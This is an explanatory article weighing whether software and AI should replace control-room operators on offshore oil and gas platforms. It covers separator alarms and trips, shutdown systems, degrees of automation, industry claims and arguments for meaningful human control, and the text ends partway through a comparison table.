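# Replacing control-room operators with intelligent machines in offshore oil and gas operations

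## What control-room operators do and what already runs automatically

An offshore oil and gas installation is a fixed platform or floating vessel that brings up oil and gas from wells under the seabed, separates them and sends them towards land. Operators in a central control room watch the process on screens, adjust it, and act when something goes wrong. Computers already do most of the second-by-second control, and some engineers want software, including AI, to take over much or all of the rest. People disagree about whether that would make an installation safer. Some would let machines run the plant, some would keep operators in command, and others would rely for safety on automatic shutdown equipment that works whatever the operator or the control software has done.

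### The plant

A well delivers a mixture of oil, gas and water. An adjustable valve at the top of the well, called the choke, controls the flow rate. The mixture flows into a separator, a steel vessel large enough for the flow to slow down and for gravity to sort it. Gas collects at the top, water at the bottom and oil in between, and each leaves by its own outlet. Compressors then raise the gas to pipeline pressure, pumps send the oil to a pipeline or a tanker, and a treatment unit cleans the water. A flare burns any gas the plant cannot take.

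Trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. If a valve closes in the export line, pressure climbs everywhere upstream. If a pipeline delivers a slug, a sudden plug of liquid, the separator can fill faster than it drains. Liquid that spills into the gas outlet can then wreck a compressor.

### The operator's work

*Automation & Digitalization in the petroleum industry* (Ueland and Tuntland, 2017) describes the control-room operator's job from the Norwegian safety regulator's perspective. The operator monitors the process, adjusts production to match the plan, responds to alarms, handles work permits with field operators, and makes the first loudspeaker announcement when the general alarm goes off.

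In normal operation, much of the manual work concerns production limits. Grimholt's 2018 lecture on what it would take to run a platform without operators, *Operatorless Processing Plants*, describes a plant short of gas-handling capacity, where the operator throttles the wells by hand until the plant only just avoids flaring. When slugs arrive, the operator chokes a well back, giving up some production to avoid a trip (an automatic stop).

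The operator is busier during start-up, opening wells, bringing vessels up to pressure and starting machines in the right order, with controllers that often do not suit the task. Grimholt notes that engineers tune these controllers to respond slowly, which smooths the flow to downstream units, but start-up usually calls for a fast response. Some plants now automate parts of this work as a pre-programmed series of steps that one command starts.

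Control-room operators also take part in maintenance. Before anyone opens a pipe, someone has to depressurise, drain and isolate it. *Work Permit Level 1*, a form from the Norwegian industry association Offshore Norge, lists these preparations along with gas measurements, and has lines for the control-room technician, the area technician and the supervisor. Operators also switch off protection deliberately. To test a pressure sensor that belongs to a shutdown function, a technician isolates the sensor and pumps it up to the trip pressure, while the control room blocks the function's output so that the test does not stop production. Lundteigen (2026) adds in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that operators must keep such outages within their time limit and make sure that substitute measures work in the meantime. Protection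 during the test therefore depends partly on the operator knowing what is switched off.

In an emergency, the operator works out what has happened, shuts down whatever has not already stopped, and alerts the crew. Ordinary operator screens often run on Windows-based computers, so Norwegian control rooms also have a critical action panel, a board of lamps and pushbuttons with its own wiring. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Control Rooms, Alarm and Utility Systems* that the operator can use this panel to trigger an emergency shutdown, start fire pumps or cut the power. The control room stays on emergency power after such a shutdown but loses readings from field equipment that has stopped working, so the operator may have the least information in the most serious emergencies.

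At least two or three operators usually share the control room. They depend on field operators out in the plant. According to Lundteigen, field operators' sight, hearing and sense of smell have prevented many accidents. A plant without field operators needs cameras and sensors to make up for their absence.

The driller works from a cabin on the rig, lowering and turning the drill pipe, pumping drilling fluid, and watching for signs that oil or gas is entering the well. While a production operator mostly tries to hold a known plant steady, a driller works on a well that nobody can see into and that changes as it gets deeper. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), a method for reviewing control rooms, still classes the driller's cabin as a type of control room, and both jobs involve reading screens, sorting alarms and deciding under time pressure. Drilling accidents are therefore useful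 evidence on how people cope with confusing signals, but much weaker evidence on whether software could run a separator.

### Control, alarms and shutdown

The process control system keeps pressures, levels, temperatures and flows near their set values by reading sensors, running control programs and moving valves. It does this continuously and automatically, although the operator chooses the set values and can take over by hand. On large plants, the system handles up to 250,000 signals, according to ABB's *Oil and Gas Handbook*.

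Operators once did far more of the control work themselves. When the Ekofisk 2/4 T platform started up in the North Sea in 1974, compressed-air tubes ran from the instruments to panels around its control room, and operators adjusted the controllers there. Lundteigen remarks that an operator had to move fast once alarms began to sound.

An alarm only alerts a person, who must then act on the plant. Further barriers back up the alarms. A barrier is any measure that prevents an accident or limits its consequences. It can be equipment, an action that people must carry out, or the presence of people competent to carry it out.

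Most of the technical safety systems lie dormant in normal running and act only on demand. Lundteigen (2026), in *Introductory Topics*, gives the reason for building them separately from the control system: a failure of the control system may be the very event that they have to deal with. An offshore plant typically has these:

- **Process shutdown** acts automatically. When one of its own sensors passes a limit, it closes valves and stops machines around one part of the plant, and leaves the electric power on.
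- **Relief valves** are mechanical. They open under excess pressure and let gas out to the flare, with no electronics involved. Havtil's *§ 34 Process safety system*, a rule of the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, requires two independent levels of protection for process equipment, and a process shutdown function paired with a relief valve is the usual way to comply.
- **Fire and gas detection** also acts automatically. On a confirmed detection it can start fire pumps, release extinguishing agents, stop ventilation and pass a signal to the emergency shutdown system.
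- **Emergency shutdown** works across the whole installation. It closes the valves that isolate wells and pipelines, cuts main power and other ignition sources, and can release gas pressure. A confirmed fire or gas leak can start it automatically; in other cases a person has to press the button.

Emergency shutdown comes in levels. On the offshore plants Lundteigen describes, the top level is for abandoning the platform, and each level sets off the one below it, down to process shutdown. Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system* requires the system to work independently of other systems and people to be able to trigger it by hand from the control centre and from stations around the facility.

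Machines already act alone when a pressure, level or gas reading crosses a limit. People handle events that no sensor has confirmed, and the period between an alarm and a trip. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator, notes that companies often count certain alarms, and the operator's response to them, as risk reduction against major accidents. But the operator usually learns of the problem and corrects it through the control system, so the human layer, as Lundteigen points out, is not fully independent of the layer beneath it.

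Every shutdown is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which it can stay without immediate danger. For an oil and gas process, this normally means closing valves, stopping flow and, if necessary, releasing pressure. Designers make equipment fail toward this state, for instance by fitting a shutdown valve with a spring that closes it when its power supply fails. Having a safe state makes it far easier to automate stopping the plant than running it, because the shutdown logic only has to compare a measurement with a limit, not diagnose the fault.

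Some offshore systems can't be made safe by switching them off altogether, so they need a second, independent means of control. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study by the classification company DNV for Havtil, names dynamic positioning, which uses thrusters to hold a floating rig in place, and ballasting, which keeps it level. Even on a process plant, a shutdown at the wrong moment can make matters worse.

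### A rising level in a separator

A separator is a vessel that separates gas from liquid. *Savvy Separator*, a series of articles for engineers in Oil and Gas Facilities, describes five liquid levels: a normal level, low and high alarms, and low and high trips beyond the alarms. The Norwegian design standard NORSOK P-002 specifies at least 100 millimetres and at least 30 seconds between neighbouring levels. Suppose a vessel has exactly this minimum spacing and its liquid outlet valve sticks while the wells keep flowing.

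The level starts to climb. A sensor sends the new value to the controller, which calculates a signal for the valve, typically in this form:

u = K · (e + (1/T) · ∫ e dt)

Here e is the measured level minus the set level, and K and T are constants that engineers tune. The first term opens the valve in proportion to the error, and the second keeps opening it as long as the error lasts. The controller receives only one number, which does not show why it changed. It signals the valve to open further, but the valve does not move. The operator has had no alarm yet and will notice the problem only by looking at the right trend on the right screen.

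After 30 seconds or more, the level reaches the high alarm. The operator hears a sound, sees a line in the alarm list with a priority and an equipment number, and can open the trends behind it. Grimholt lists the next questions as whether there is a large disturbance, whether the level measurement is correct, and whether the valve is working. If inflow has jumped, a slug is the likely cause, and choking a well will help. If a second level instrument gives a different reading, the first sensor is suspect. If the controller output is at fully open and the outflow has not risen, the valve has probably stuck, and someone may have to go out to it. Grimholt adds that it would probably be unacceptable to shut down a platform over a faulty sensor, which is a good part of the reason for having a person make this diagnosis.

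How long the operator has depends on how badly the valve has stuck. If the designers counted their 30 seconds with the outlet fully blocked, the time from alarm to trip is

t = 30 / (1 − f) seconds,

where f is the share of the inflow that still gets out. With the outlet blocked, f is zero and the operator has half a minute. If four-fifths of the flow still escapes, there are two and a half minutes; if nine-tenths does, five minutes.

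*Savvy Separator* says control-room operators typically take 15–25 seconds to respond to an alarm. In the blocked case, that leaves 5–15 seconds for the remedy to take effect, and nobody can reach a valve on another deck in that time. A guideline from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association classes any alarm that needs a response within five minutes as "immediate", so every case worked out here falls in that class or at its edge. These times assume a single alarm, but many can arrive together in a real upset. Where there is no time to react, *Savvy Separator* advises installing only the trip, without an alarm, so ordinary design practice already leaves the operator out of the decision for the fastest faults.

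If nothing has stopped the liquid level from rising, it reaches the high trip. When the reading from a separate sensor reaches the limit, the process shutdown system cuts the signal holding the inlet valve open, and the valve closes. This happens without anyone's approval, and the system does not diagnose the cause. The operator sees the trip on the screen, checks that the valve has closed, and then has to find the cause and restart the plant. If the valve stays open, liquid can flow into the gas system. Protection then depends on the trips on downstream equipment, relief valves and, after a leak, gas detection and emergency shutdown.

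All of this assumes that the level readings are right, and often they are not. Level instruments and controllers account for more than 70% of reported separator failures, according to Oil and Gas Facilities. A common type of sensor infers the level from a pressure difference:

h ≈ Δp / (ρ · g)

where ρ is the density that engineers assumed for the liquid and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Say they assumed 850 kilograms per cubic metre, and the liquid, full of gas bubbles, really has 700. A true level of 1.20 metres then shows as 0.99 metres, and a trip set at 1.20 metres will not act until the liquid stands at about 1.46. In the worst case liquid leaves with the gas and there is neither an alarm nor a trip. The operator, the controller and the shutdown system can all be wrong together if their sensors share the same false assumption, and separate wiring does not cure that. Where two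 electronic shutdown systems guard the same equipment, Lundteigen recommends some diversity between them, such as different types of sensor.

### Degrees of automation

A plant can be run in several ways that fall between having an operator turn every valve and having no operator at all. The example of the stuck valve shows how they differ.

| Degree | What happens when the level rises |
|---|---|
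| Manual control | The operator watches the level and adjusts valves directly. |
| Advice | Software identifies a stuck valve and recommends choking a well. The operator decides and does it. |
| Approval of each action | Software prepares the command to the choke and sends it only after the operator accepts. |
| Supervision | Software chokes the well. The operator watches and can intervene. |
| Full autonomy | Software deals with the fault, including one that nobody foresaw, and needs no operator. |

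Published scales divide levels of automation differently. *Autonomous Systems* (2012), a white paper from the Norwegian Society of Automatic Control (NFA), borrows six levels from the US Navy, from "human operated" to "fully autonomous", and places traditional control systems at the second and third. It has no separate level for systems in which a person approves each action. Markussen and colleagues use three broad groups: decision support, control under human supervision, and autonomous applications.

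This section lists approval separately from supervision because people call both "human in the loop", even though a slow operator affects them differently. Software that needs approval does nothing until the operator responds, while software that is only supervised keeps acting, whether or not its actions are correct.

Degrees of automation apply to individual tasks rather than whole platforms. On one installation, the level controller may run under supervision while an operator starts the wells by hand and a process shutdown function closes valves without human involvement. NFA rates a combined system by its least autonomous component, so a plant with a single manual task counts as manual. This label is cautious, but it hides how much of the plant already runs automatically.

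NFA calls a system autonomous only if it can handle unforeseen situations, whereas automation follows a link from sensor to action that somebody programmed beforehand. By this definition, process shutdown is automation, even though it acts without a person, and it is deliberately narrow. Grimholt uses a looser definition, under which a system is autonomous if it solves its task without outside intervention. Grimholt's example is a lift, which meets the definition unless the power fails or someone stands in the doorway.

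### Moving, assisting and replacing the operator

A company that announces a platform without a control-room crew may have made any of three changes, and they have different consequences for safety.

A platform with no control-room operator on board may still have one onshore or on another platform, with much the same screens and the same authority. That operator is farther from the plant and the field operators, and depends on a data link. For remote control rooms, the Norwegian standard NORSOK I-002 requires a separate, secure link for the critical action panel. The move is also reversible. Aker BP ran its Ivar Aasen platform from an office in Trondheim until 2024, when it decided to take control back offshore. Because a single control centre can serve several installations, a company can end up with fewer operators per platform even though no machine has taken over a decision.

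Normally unmanned installations, which have no permanent crew, take this furthest. Grimholt cites Oseberg H, which began production in October 2018 as the first unmanned wellhead platform on the Norwegian shelf. On a platform without a crew, a person elsewhere may still decide when to open a well, or the decision may be automated.

Assisting the operator means adding an advisory system, which is software that recommends actions for a person to decide on and carry out. The operator formally keeps full authority, but in practice that authority depends on whether they can check the advice. Markussen and colleagues observe that systems once regarded as advisory have become more critical as decisions have come to depend on software analysis, and that AI may make wrong results harder to notice. An operator who has half a minute before a trip and no second source of information can do little except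 accept the recommendation.

Replacing the operator means that software both decides and acts. Software already does this for single tasks such as level control. Replacing the whole job would require another way to do everything else in it, including telling a stuck valve from a bad sensor, keeping track of which protections are switched off for testing, signing for the state of the plant before someone opens a pipe, and making the first announcement to the crew. Moving the operator onshore and automating the work can happen separately or together. An operator in an onshore office may still start wells manually, while one on the platform may supervise software that does nearly everything.

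## The case for letting machines run the plant

ABB, which makes control systems for many Norwegian platforms, made an early and ambitious case for letting machines run the plant. In *Artificial intelligence in autonomous operation of oil and gas facilities*, Devold and Fjellheim (2019) called for "autonomous plants with no people". Automatic controls would start the plant, change its production and shut it down. Software would predict which equipment needed maintenance, and robots and drones would take over jobs that had required a person on site.

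The Norwegian oil company Aker BP has a similar goal for Yggdrasil, a group of North Sea fields that should start producing in 2027. Its operations director, Kristian Bay Næss, describes the long-term ambition in the company's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* as "a high degree of autonomous operations". Siemens Energy supplies control equipment for Yggdrasil's three platforms, and its vice president Gerhard Koch argues in POWER that AI is making a "one-button start-up" achievable. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, makes a related case for AI in drilling, saying it lets each engineer look after more rigs.

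Put together, their argument has five premises:

- People offshore face fire, explosion and helicopter travel.
- Software can watch thousands of signals at once and does not get tired.
- Software does a task the same way every time, and people don't.
- Experienced operators are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know.
- Fewer people cost less.

All five arguments are at least partly true, but some make a stronger case for an unstaffed platform or improved monitoring than for replacing the operator with a machine.

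### The danger of being offshore

About 25,000 people work offshore in Norway, according to Knudsen (2025), the head of Havtil. None of them died in an accident there in 2025. Havtil (2026) counts 23 serious injuries that year, or 0.53 per million hours worked, and 32 incidents that could have become major accidents. Five of these were oil or gas leaks, none of which caught fire. By Havtil's definition, no Norwegian installation has had a major accident since 1990. But helicopters carrying offshore workers crashed in 1997 and 2016, and Havtil attributes a large share of workers' total risk to helicopters. Offshore deaths are also rare in Britain and Australia. HSE (2022) reports four in the ten years to 2021, and NOPSEMA (2026), the Australian regulator, reports none in 2025.

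IOGP, the international association of oil and gas producers, publishes a worldwide fatal accident rate, the number of deaths per 100 million hours worked. In 2023 its members' rate was 0.59 offshore and 0.90 onshore. At the offshore rate, someone who works 2,000 hours a year has about a 1 in 85,000 chance of dying in a work accident that year. The onshore rate was higher, but an office in Stavanger is much safer than an onshore drilling site.

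Averages like these can hide the risk of rare disasters. Of the 32 people who died in 2024, 13 were killed by explosions, fires and burns in only five incidents, and one died in air transport, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). In 2025, deaths rose to 52 and the fatal accident rate rose by 75%, as Frost (2026) reports for IOGP in *Monthly Reflections June 2026*. On 28 June 2026, a Saudi Aramco helicopter crashed at Ras Tanura and killed all 14 people on board, according to Gharaibeh (2026) in *Aramco Helicopter Crash In Ras Tanura Kills All 14 On Board*. The helicopter was returning from an offshore platform, according to Fakti.bg's *14 killed in helicopter crash in Saudi Arabia*.

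Offshore work is dangerous, but control-room operators are a small part of the workforce that faces the danger. Devold and Fjellheim argue that a company needs 20 people to fill a single job on site, once it has covered rest, holidays and sick leave. That looks high, because with 12-hour shifts and a rotation of two weeks on and four weeks off, a post staffed around the clock takes six people, plus some more to cover holidays and sick leave. Only two of them are on board at any time. The wage bill depends on how many people share the post, but exposure to danger depends on the hours spent offshore, so a control room with three posts exposes about six operators at a time.

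Most other people offshore do different work. Frost lists maintenance, land transport and drilling as the activities with the most frequent fatal accidents in 2025. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) identifies failure to isolate equipment properly before work on it as one of the main causes of oil and gas leaks in British waters. Even the automatic shutdown systems need people nearby, since much of their testing and inspection is manual, according to NTNU's *Safety-critical systems for unmanned facilities*. If software took over the control room now, the technicians who do this work would still have to fly out.

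Moving the control room would protect the operators just as well as replacing them. ADNOC already runs its offshore SARB field from an island 20 kilometres away, JPT reports. Protecting everyone else requires a platform that needs few visits. Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026) says Yggdrasil's Munin platform will have no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck, and maintenance crews will come by ship. Frost mentions three accidents within five weeks in 2026 that killed 30 people, one during lifeboat maintenance, one in a process plant and one in a helicopter. Two of those three kinds of accident can't happen on a platform without lifeboats or a helideck. Munin will still have human operators, who will work in Stavanger.

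Keeping people off a platform indirectly supports machine control, because a bad decision by software could still wreck equipment and pollute the sea but would be unlikely to kill anyone. That is a good reason to try more autonomy on empty platforms first. This argument is weakest during maintenance visits, when people are on board and protective functions may be switched off. A company could reasonably let software run the plant when it is empty and hand control to an operator before a crew arrives.

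### What remains once the operator is ashore

Operators in onshore control rooms no longer face fires or helicopter flights, but they still have to watch the plant at night. Tiredness is a problem in the industry. In Havtil's 2025 survey of offshore workers, people on swing shifts, who change between day and night work, rated their sleep worst, and 44.8% of respondents had worked more than five hours of overtime on their latest trip. The survey covered all kinds of offshore jobs, and operators onshore can at least sleep at home. Software does not get tired and can monitor far more equipment than a person can. Offshore Engineer's *The Journey to Autonomous Operations* describes an ABB system on Equinor's Aasta Hansteen platform that monitors more than 100,000 maintenance conditions on over 4,000 pieces of equipment.

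But the harder part of the operator's job is diagnosis, and a program that doesn't get tired can still accept a false reading from a faulty level sensor. Software can also help with diagnosis while leaving the decision to the operator. ABB's *Smooth operation* describes an "Augmented Operator" that searches past alarms, process data and engineering documents to help an operator resolve an abnormal situation. It was tested on data from the Draugen platform.

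Replacing operators is justified only if the software also does better without an operator than with one. This is plausible for very fast faults, such as the fully blocked separator outlet, which leave the operator no time to check the software's advice. For a fault that develops over an hour, tirelessness alone is a much weaker reason to remove the operator.

Automated sequences are well suited to start-up, when consistency matters most and one mistake can lose as much as a week of production, according to Koch. At Equinor's Johan Castberg field, ABB expects automation to add about a week of production a year, or about 2%, partly through faster start-up and partly by avoiding shutdowns when something fails. This is a company forecast, not a measured result.

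Koch's argument about consistency is partly a warning about AI. Koch writes that an algorithm whose answer varies slightly each time may be fine for drafting a report, but in a process plant "variability is a risk". Koch therefore wants AI to work with deterministic control logic, which always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can write such logic without AI. Koch also notes that wellhead pressures change daily, so a sequence that repeats exactly the same steps will sometimes be wrong. A mistake in the program will recur at every start-up, on every platform that uses it, until someone notices. Engineers can then correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with people's habits.

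Devold makes a stronger claim about human error in *Towards fully autonomous oil and gas platforms*, which states that 80% of downtime is preventable and that operator errors cause half of that. Operators would then be responsible for 40% of all downtime. These figures deserve some caution because Devold attributes them to unnamed research and ABB sells the proposed remedy. They also measure lost production, which is a poor guide to safety because an operator who stops the plant unnecessarily adds to downtime without putting anyone in danger. And they leave out the shutdowns and accidents that operators prevented, which a machine would also have to prevent.

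The worry about retirement has some support. In Havtil's survey, people aged 51–60 are the largest age group, and the share aged 41–50 fell from 30% in 2011 to 18.6% in 2025. The survey covers the whole offshore workforce, with responses representing about a quarter of hours worked, and does not show how many control-room operators are about to leave. If many are, companies need to do something. But engineers who want to automate the job need these same people to explain how they handle rare faults and to judge whether the software handles those faults properly. Automating the job will be much harder for a company that waits until its operators have retired.

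### How much money replacement would save

Cost is probably the strongest reason to replace operators who are already ashore. Staffing an onshore post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people working 1,700 hours each. Moving the post ashore does not remove that expense. DNV's *Aker BP seeks operational success on Yggrasil through an advanced digital twin* lists low onshore staffing as part of the company's strategy, alongside low offshore staffing.

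Companies advertise savings much larger than control-room wages. Devold suggests that autonomous operation could cut operating costs by as much as 30%. ADIPEC's *Aker BP*, a promotional article from an energy trade event, cites savings of up to $30 million a year. If a control room has three posts, each post takes five people, and each person costs $200,000 a year, replacing all of them would save $3 million a year. Most of the promised money would have to come from elsewhere, such as simpler platforms, fewer flights and less downtime. Devold says in Offshore Engineer that some of the industry's biggest savings have come in design and engineering, as companies moved from manned to remotely operated and then unmanned installations. Some staffing costs disappear without AI. Yggdrasil will have one onshore control room instead of two because Aker BP became the operator of the whole area, according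 to Offshore's *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management*.

The claims about production also differ widely. The ADIPEC article puts the extra revenue from better uptime at up to $120,000 per site. On a field producing 140,000 barrels a day, at $72 a barrel, ABB's extra week would bring in about $70 million, while $120,000 would be about 17 minutes of production. Figures like these are not a sound basis for a staffing decision without seeing how the companies calculated them.

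In August 2026, ADNOC announced that its real-time operations centre, built with the oilfield services company SLB, covered more than 120 onshore and offshore rigs. The centre's software combines live drilling data, looks for early signs of problems and prepares reports. ADNOC (2026) says this cuts engineering effort by 30–40% and lets each engineer support two to three times as many rigs. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the effort per rig falls by a fraction r, one engineer can support 1/(1 − r) times as many rigs, so a 40% cut gives about 1.7 times as many. Doubling the number needs a 50% cut, and tripling it needs 67%. ADNOC may have measured effort across a wider range of tasks, or engineers may now pay less attention to each rig.

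The centre monitors and analyses drilling, but drillers still run the rigs. This is evidence that fewer people can watch more operations, but only weak evidence that software can control them. If one control-room operator covered several platforms, more than one could need attention at the same time. If each platform needed the operator's full attention 2% of the time, independently of the others, an operator responsible for three platforms would face trouble on at least two at once for about 10 hours a year. With six platforms, it would be about 50 hours. Trouble would overlap more often on platforms that share a pipeline, because one blockage can disrupt them all. The company would then need either spare operators, which would reduce the saving, or software that can handle trouble as well as routine operation.

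### Where the companies stop short

Devold goes furthest, expecting fully autonomous offshore platforms within 5–10 years. Devold says the obstacles include laws written for manned plants and the difficulty of scaling up from a prototype to a facility with more than 30,000 inputs and outputs. ABB would first install autonomous systems alongside conventional operation and use the results to persuade regulators.

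Yet even Devold accepts, in the Offshore Engineer article, that unmanned installations still need someone at a central facility to monitor operations. Devold and Fjellheim write of "zero operators" but also describe dashboards for a "remote operator", so they mean a plant with no people on site. ABB likewise expected operators of the platform that became Munin to work onshore. Aker BP plans to keep a small team in its operations centre at all times, working beside control-room technicians. The AI agents it will use from the first day are for maintenance and planning. One of Koch's design requirements for industrial AI is that "human operators retain final authority", and Koch calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

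Some of this may be tact towards nervous customers and regulators. Devold describes a ferry steered remotely with ABB technology through a test area near Helsinki, with a person on board and an emergency stop button "for peace of mind". But Devold also argues for keeping people involved on safety grounds, because catastrophes usually come from several problems that together overwhelm the system, which must then be able to call for human help. If so, the person who remains will mostly handle situations that the software could not.

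## The case for keeping operators in command

People who want operators to stay in command agree with Devold that an automated plant must be able to call for human help. They doubt that operators will be much help if their job has been reduced to waiting for the call. Jan Tore Ludvigsen is head of organisational safety and human factors (the study of how people work with technology) at Equinor, Norway's largest oil and gas company. He wants to keep machine learning out of control systems until companies can document that it is reliable and that people can stay in control of it. He says in Havtil's *AI on human terms* that the uncertainty outweighs the possible benefits for now, particularly for safety-critical work in control rooms.

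Ludvigsen is not against AI. He credits machine learning with documented savings in maintenance, and Equinor has more than 150 AI tools in its register. But Equinor dropped an AI assistant for the control room after testing it with operators in a simulator. Ludvigsen and two colleagues have also described how AI could itself serve as a barrier, for example by shutting down equipment. His objection would therefore no longer hold if someone produced the evidence.

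Mats Thune, secretary of the Norwegian offshore union SAFE, says in the union's *Kunstig intelligens og jobbene våre* (2025) that AI must never replace human control, and that people must make the final decisions in critical situations. To defend "never", SAFE needs an argument that would hold even if tests showed that the software was better than the operator.

### Events nobody foresaw

Accidents often begin with a combination of faults that the designers did not anticipate. A conventional program has no instructions for it, and a trained model's data may include nothing like it. An operator who understands how the plant works can at least try to reason it out.

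*Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations* (Johnsen and Winge, 2023) reviewed research on automation in the industry and concluded that automated systems can't be expected to handle safety-critical operations faultlessly without human oversight. The conclusion rests partly on a 2021 literature review in which Cummings argued that AI cannot reason about cause and effect and so cannot work out what an action will lead to. This was a fair description of the pattern-recognition software of the time, but it is out of date for the best models of 2026.

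A better argument is that a plant's records provide little evidence of how a model would handle an incident. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that plants record a great deal of normal operation and very few incidents. A model trained on those records therefore learns least about incidents, when its decisions matter most. A more capable model might still reason its way through an unfamiliar fault, but the company can't confirm that in advance from the plant's records. Some models also keep learning after a company has approved them, so they may no longer behave as they did when they passed the tests. Ringstad and colleagues therefore want qualification to continue for as long as the software is in use.

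People sometimes cope very well with the unexpected. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites US Airways Flight 1549, which hit a flock of birds soon after take-off and lost all engine power. The pilots took two minutes to decide what to do and landed on the Hudson River. They had long experience and an excellent cockpit, and Johnsen and Park regard their speed as exceptional.

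People also struggle with unforeseen events. Sandhåland and colleagues, whose work both SINTEF papers cite, studied 23 accidents involving supply ships in the oil and gas industry and found that in 13 of them someone had failed to perceive what was happening. Rare faults are hard for operators for much the same reason that they are hard for models. An operator who has never encountered a fault has little to learn from except a simulator.

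Machines have done better than people against some dangers. Johnsen and Winge mention an automatic system on the F-16 fighter that prevented four crashes into the ground. They also cite an analysis by Atchison, which found that automated well control would cut the risk from human failure by about 90%. Neither result shows whether operators or software would handle unfamiliar faults better. Engineers knew exactly which danger the F-16 system had to prevent, and Atchison analysed a design rather than a system in use. The 90% also covers only human failure, so any new software failures would reduce the benefit. Settling the question would require testing operators and software on the same unfamiliar faults.

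### What the sensors leave out

Ludvigsen thinks AI is better at finding patterns in large amounts of data, and people are better at putting information into context. In the separator example, the operator can know things that the level signal doesn't contain. When the reading starts to swing, the operator knows that the sea is rough and the vessel is floating. When it jumps, the operator may know that a technician has just started work on the instrument, or that a field operator has called in to say that a valve sounds wrong.

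Control systems can fail to show operators basic information about the plant. Johnsen and Winge describe remote operations in which the operator could not see whether pumps were running or cargo valves were open, and had to ask someone on site. At the Tosco Avon refinery, where an accident killed one operator and injured 46 people, operators could read some temperatures only at panels out in the plant.

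These cases show that people can supply information the control system lacks, but they are a weak argument for continuing to rely on people for it. At Tosco, getting the information meant sending people towards the danger. Johnsen and Winge conclude that remote operation should not depend on local work for anything safety-critical. Companies can install the missing sensors and give software access to work permits, weather data and maintenance logs. The argument from context is strong against software limited to process measurements, but it weakens when the software has the same information as the operator. Even then, someone has to notice when a permit is out of date or a technician has done something nobody wrote down.

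Operators also learn how a plant actually behaves, which can differ from what its designers expect. In SAFE's *Integrerte operasjoner, IO-modeller og digitalisering* (2024), a survey of 163 members mainly in drilling and well work, 45% said that new tools and systems did not work as they should, and 49% said they had to improvise when such tools failed. Unhappy members may have been more likely to answer, and few respondents would have been running a process plant. Still, software built from the written procedures would omit these workarounds. They can be useful knowledge, although SAFE itself considers the improvisation dangerous.

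Not all control-room operators have this knowledge of the plant. An inspection found that staff without adequate expertise had run an Equinor control room unsupervised, according to EnergyWatch's *Staff without adequate expertise operated Equinor control room unsupervised*. In SAFE's survey, 67% of respondents said that competence requirements had fallen when tasks moved from one job to another. Companies that want to rely on operators' knowledge have to pay to maintain it.

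### Who answers for the decision

SAFE advises its representatives to insist that responsibility lies with people, not machines. One reason is that people take more care when they will have to answer for the result or suffer from it. "When you sit on the bomb, you will react differently," Hilde-Marit Rysst, then head of SAFE, told Reuters, as quoted in Offshore Engineer's *Losing Control?*. Rysst was objecting to control rooms on land, but the argument applies even more strongly to software, which can't be injured or held accountable.

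Norway's regulator said in the same article that ultimate responsibility for remote control rested with the companies, and there is no obvious reason for that to change if software makes the decisions. But there might no longer be a person who understood a decision when it was made and can explain it after an accident. Ringstad and colleagues list confusion about roles and a loss of accountability among the risks of introducing AI.

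But accountability alone doesn't make outcomes safer. An operator can be fully answerable for a decision they lacked the time and information to get right. Fear of blame can make things worse if it stops people from reporting mistakes. Johnsen and Park want the oil industry to copy the "just culture" of aviation, which is among the safest industries. Under this approach, staff are not punished for actions in line with their training and experience, but they can still be punished for gross negligence.

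Accountability matters more when a supplier tries to shift it to the user. The EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that people can monitor the systems and intervene. Ludvigsen supports the rule but warns that suppliers can use it to avoid responsibility for mistakes they know their models make. A supplier can declare its product suitable for safety-critical work provided that a person is watching, which makes the user responsible for any mistakes that person misses. People will miss some because they get bored and trust machines too much.

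Ludvigsen compares this with drivers in eastern Norway who follow their GPS onto ski trails. Some keep going even after they can see where they are, until the car gets stuck. We can't tell from this how often a trained operator would make a similar mistake. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake a year. An operator who catches nine in ten would let one through every ten years on average, while one who catches half would let one through every two years. A supplier who counts on the operator should have to show which of these is closer to the truth.

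This objection also counts against Ludvigsen's own side, because if people are bad at monitoring, putting them in charge of a largely automatic plant is not much of a safeguard. Keeping machine learning out of the control system avoids making the problem worse, but operators already spend much of their time watching conventional automation.

His rule is also hard to follow if a company doesn't know where its AI is. Havtil found that many companies lacked a full overview of the AI they were developing, buying or using, including AI inside suppliers' products, according to PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*. Equinor has had trouble with conventional automation too. The authorities gave it until June 2026 to comply with the rules in its use of Novos, a drilling automation system, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well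 planning* (2026).

### Meaningful human control

If a supervisor with a stop button isn't enough, advocates of human command need to say what would be. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, have tried to do this in a project on meaningful human control, a term from debates about autonomous weapons. The oil and gas industry proposed the project, according to Ringstad (2020).

Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as the ability of a system to be controlled by humans, within their abilities and limitations, so as to avoid accidents affecting health, safety, security or the environment. The system includes people, technology and organisation. Control therefore depends on the whole system, and an operator's presence alone does not provide it. *Bakgrunn og resultater fra MAS prosjektet* (Johnsen, Aminoff and colleagues, 2025) adds that people must be able to understand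 the situation, decide and act, as well as have a technical means of intervening.

The table compares SINTEF's main conditions with what a company might have if it simply put someone in front of a screen.

| Stage | Meaningful human control | Bare supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers analyse the safety-critical tasks, keep alarms and workload manageable, show the situation at a glance, and test the system with its users, including in abnormal conditions. | The operator has a screen and a stop button. |
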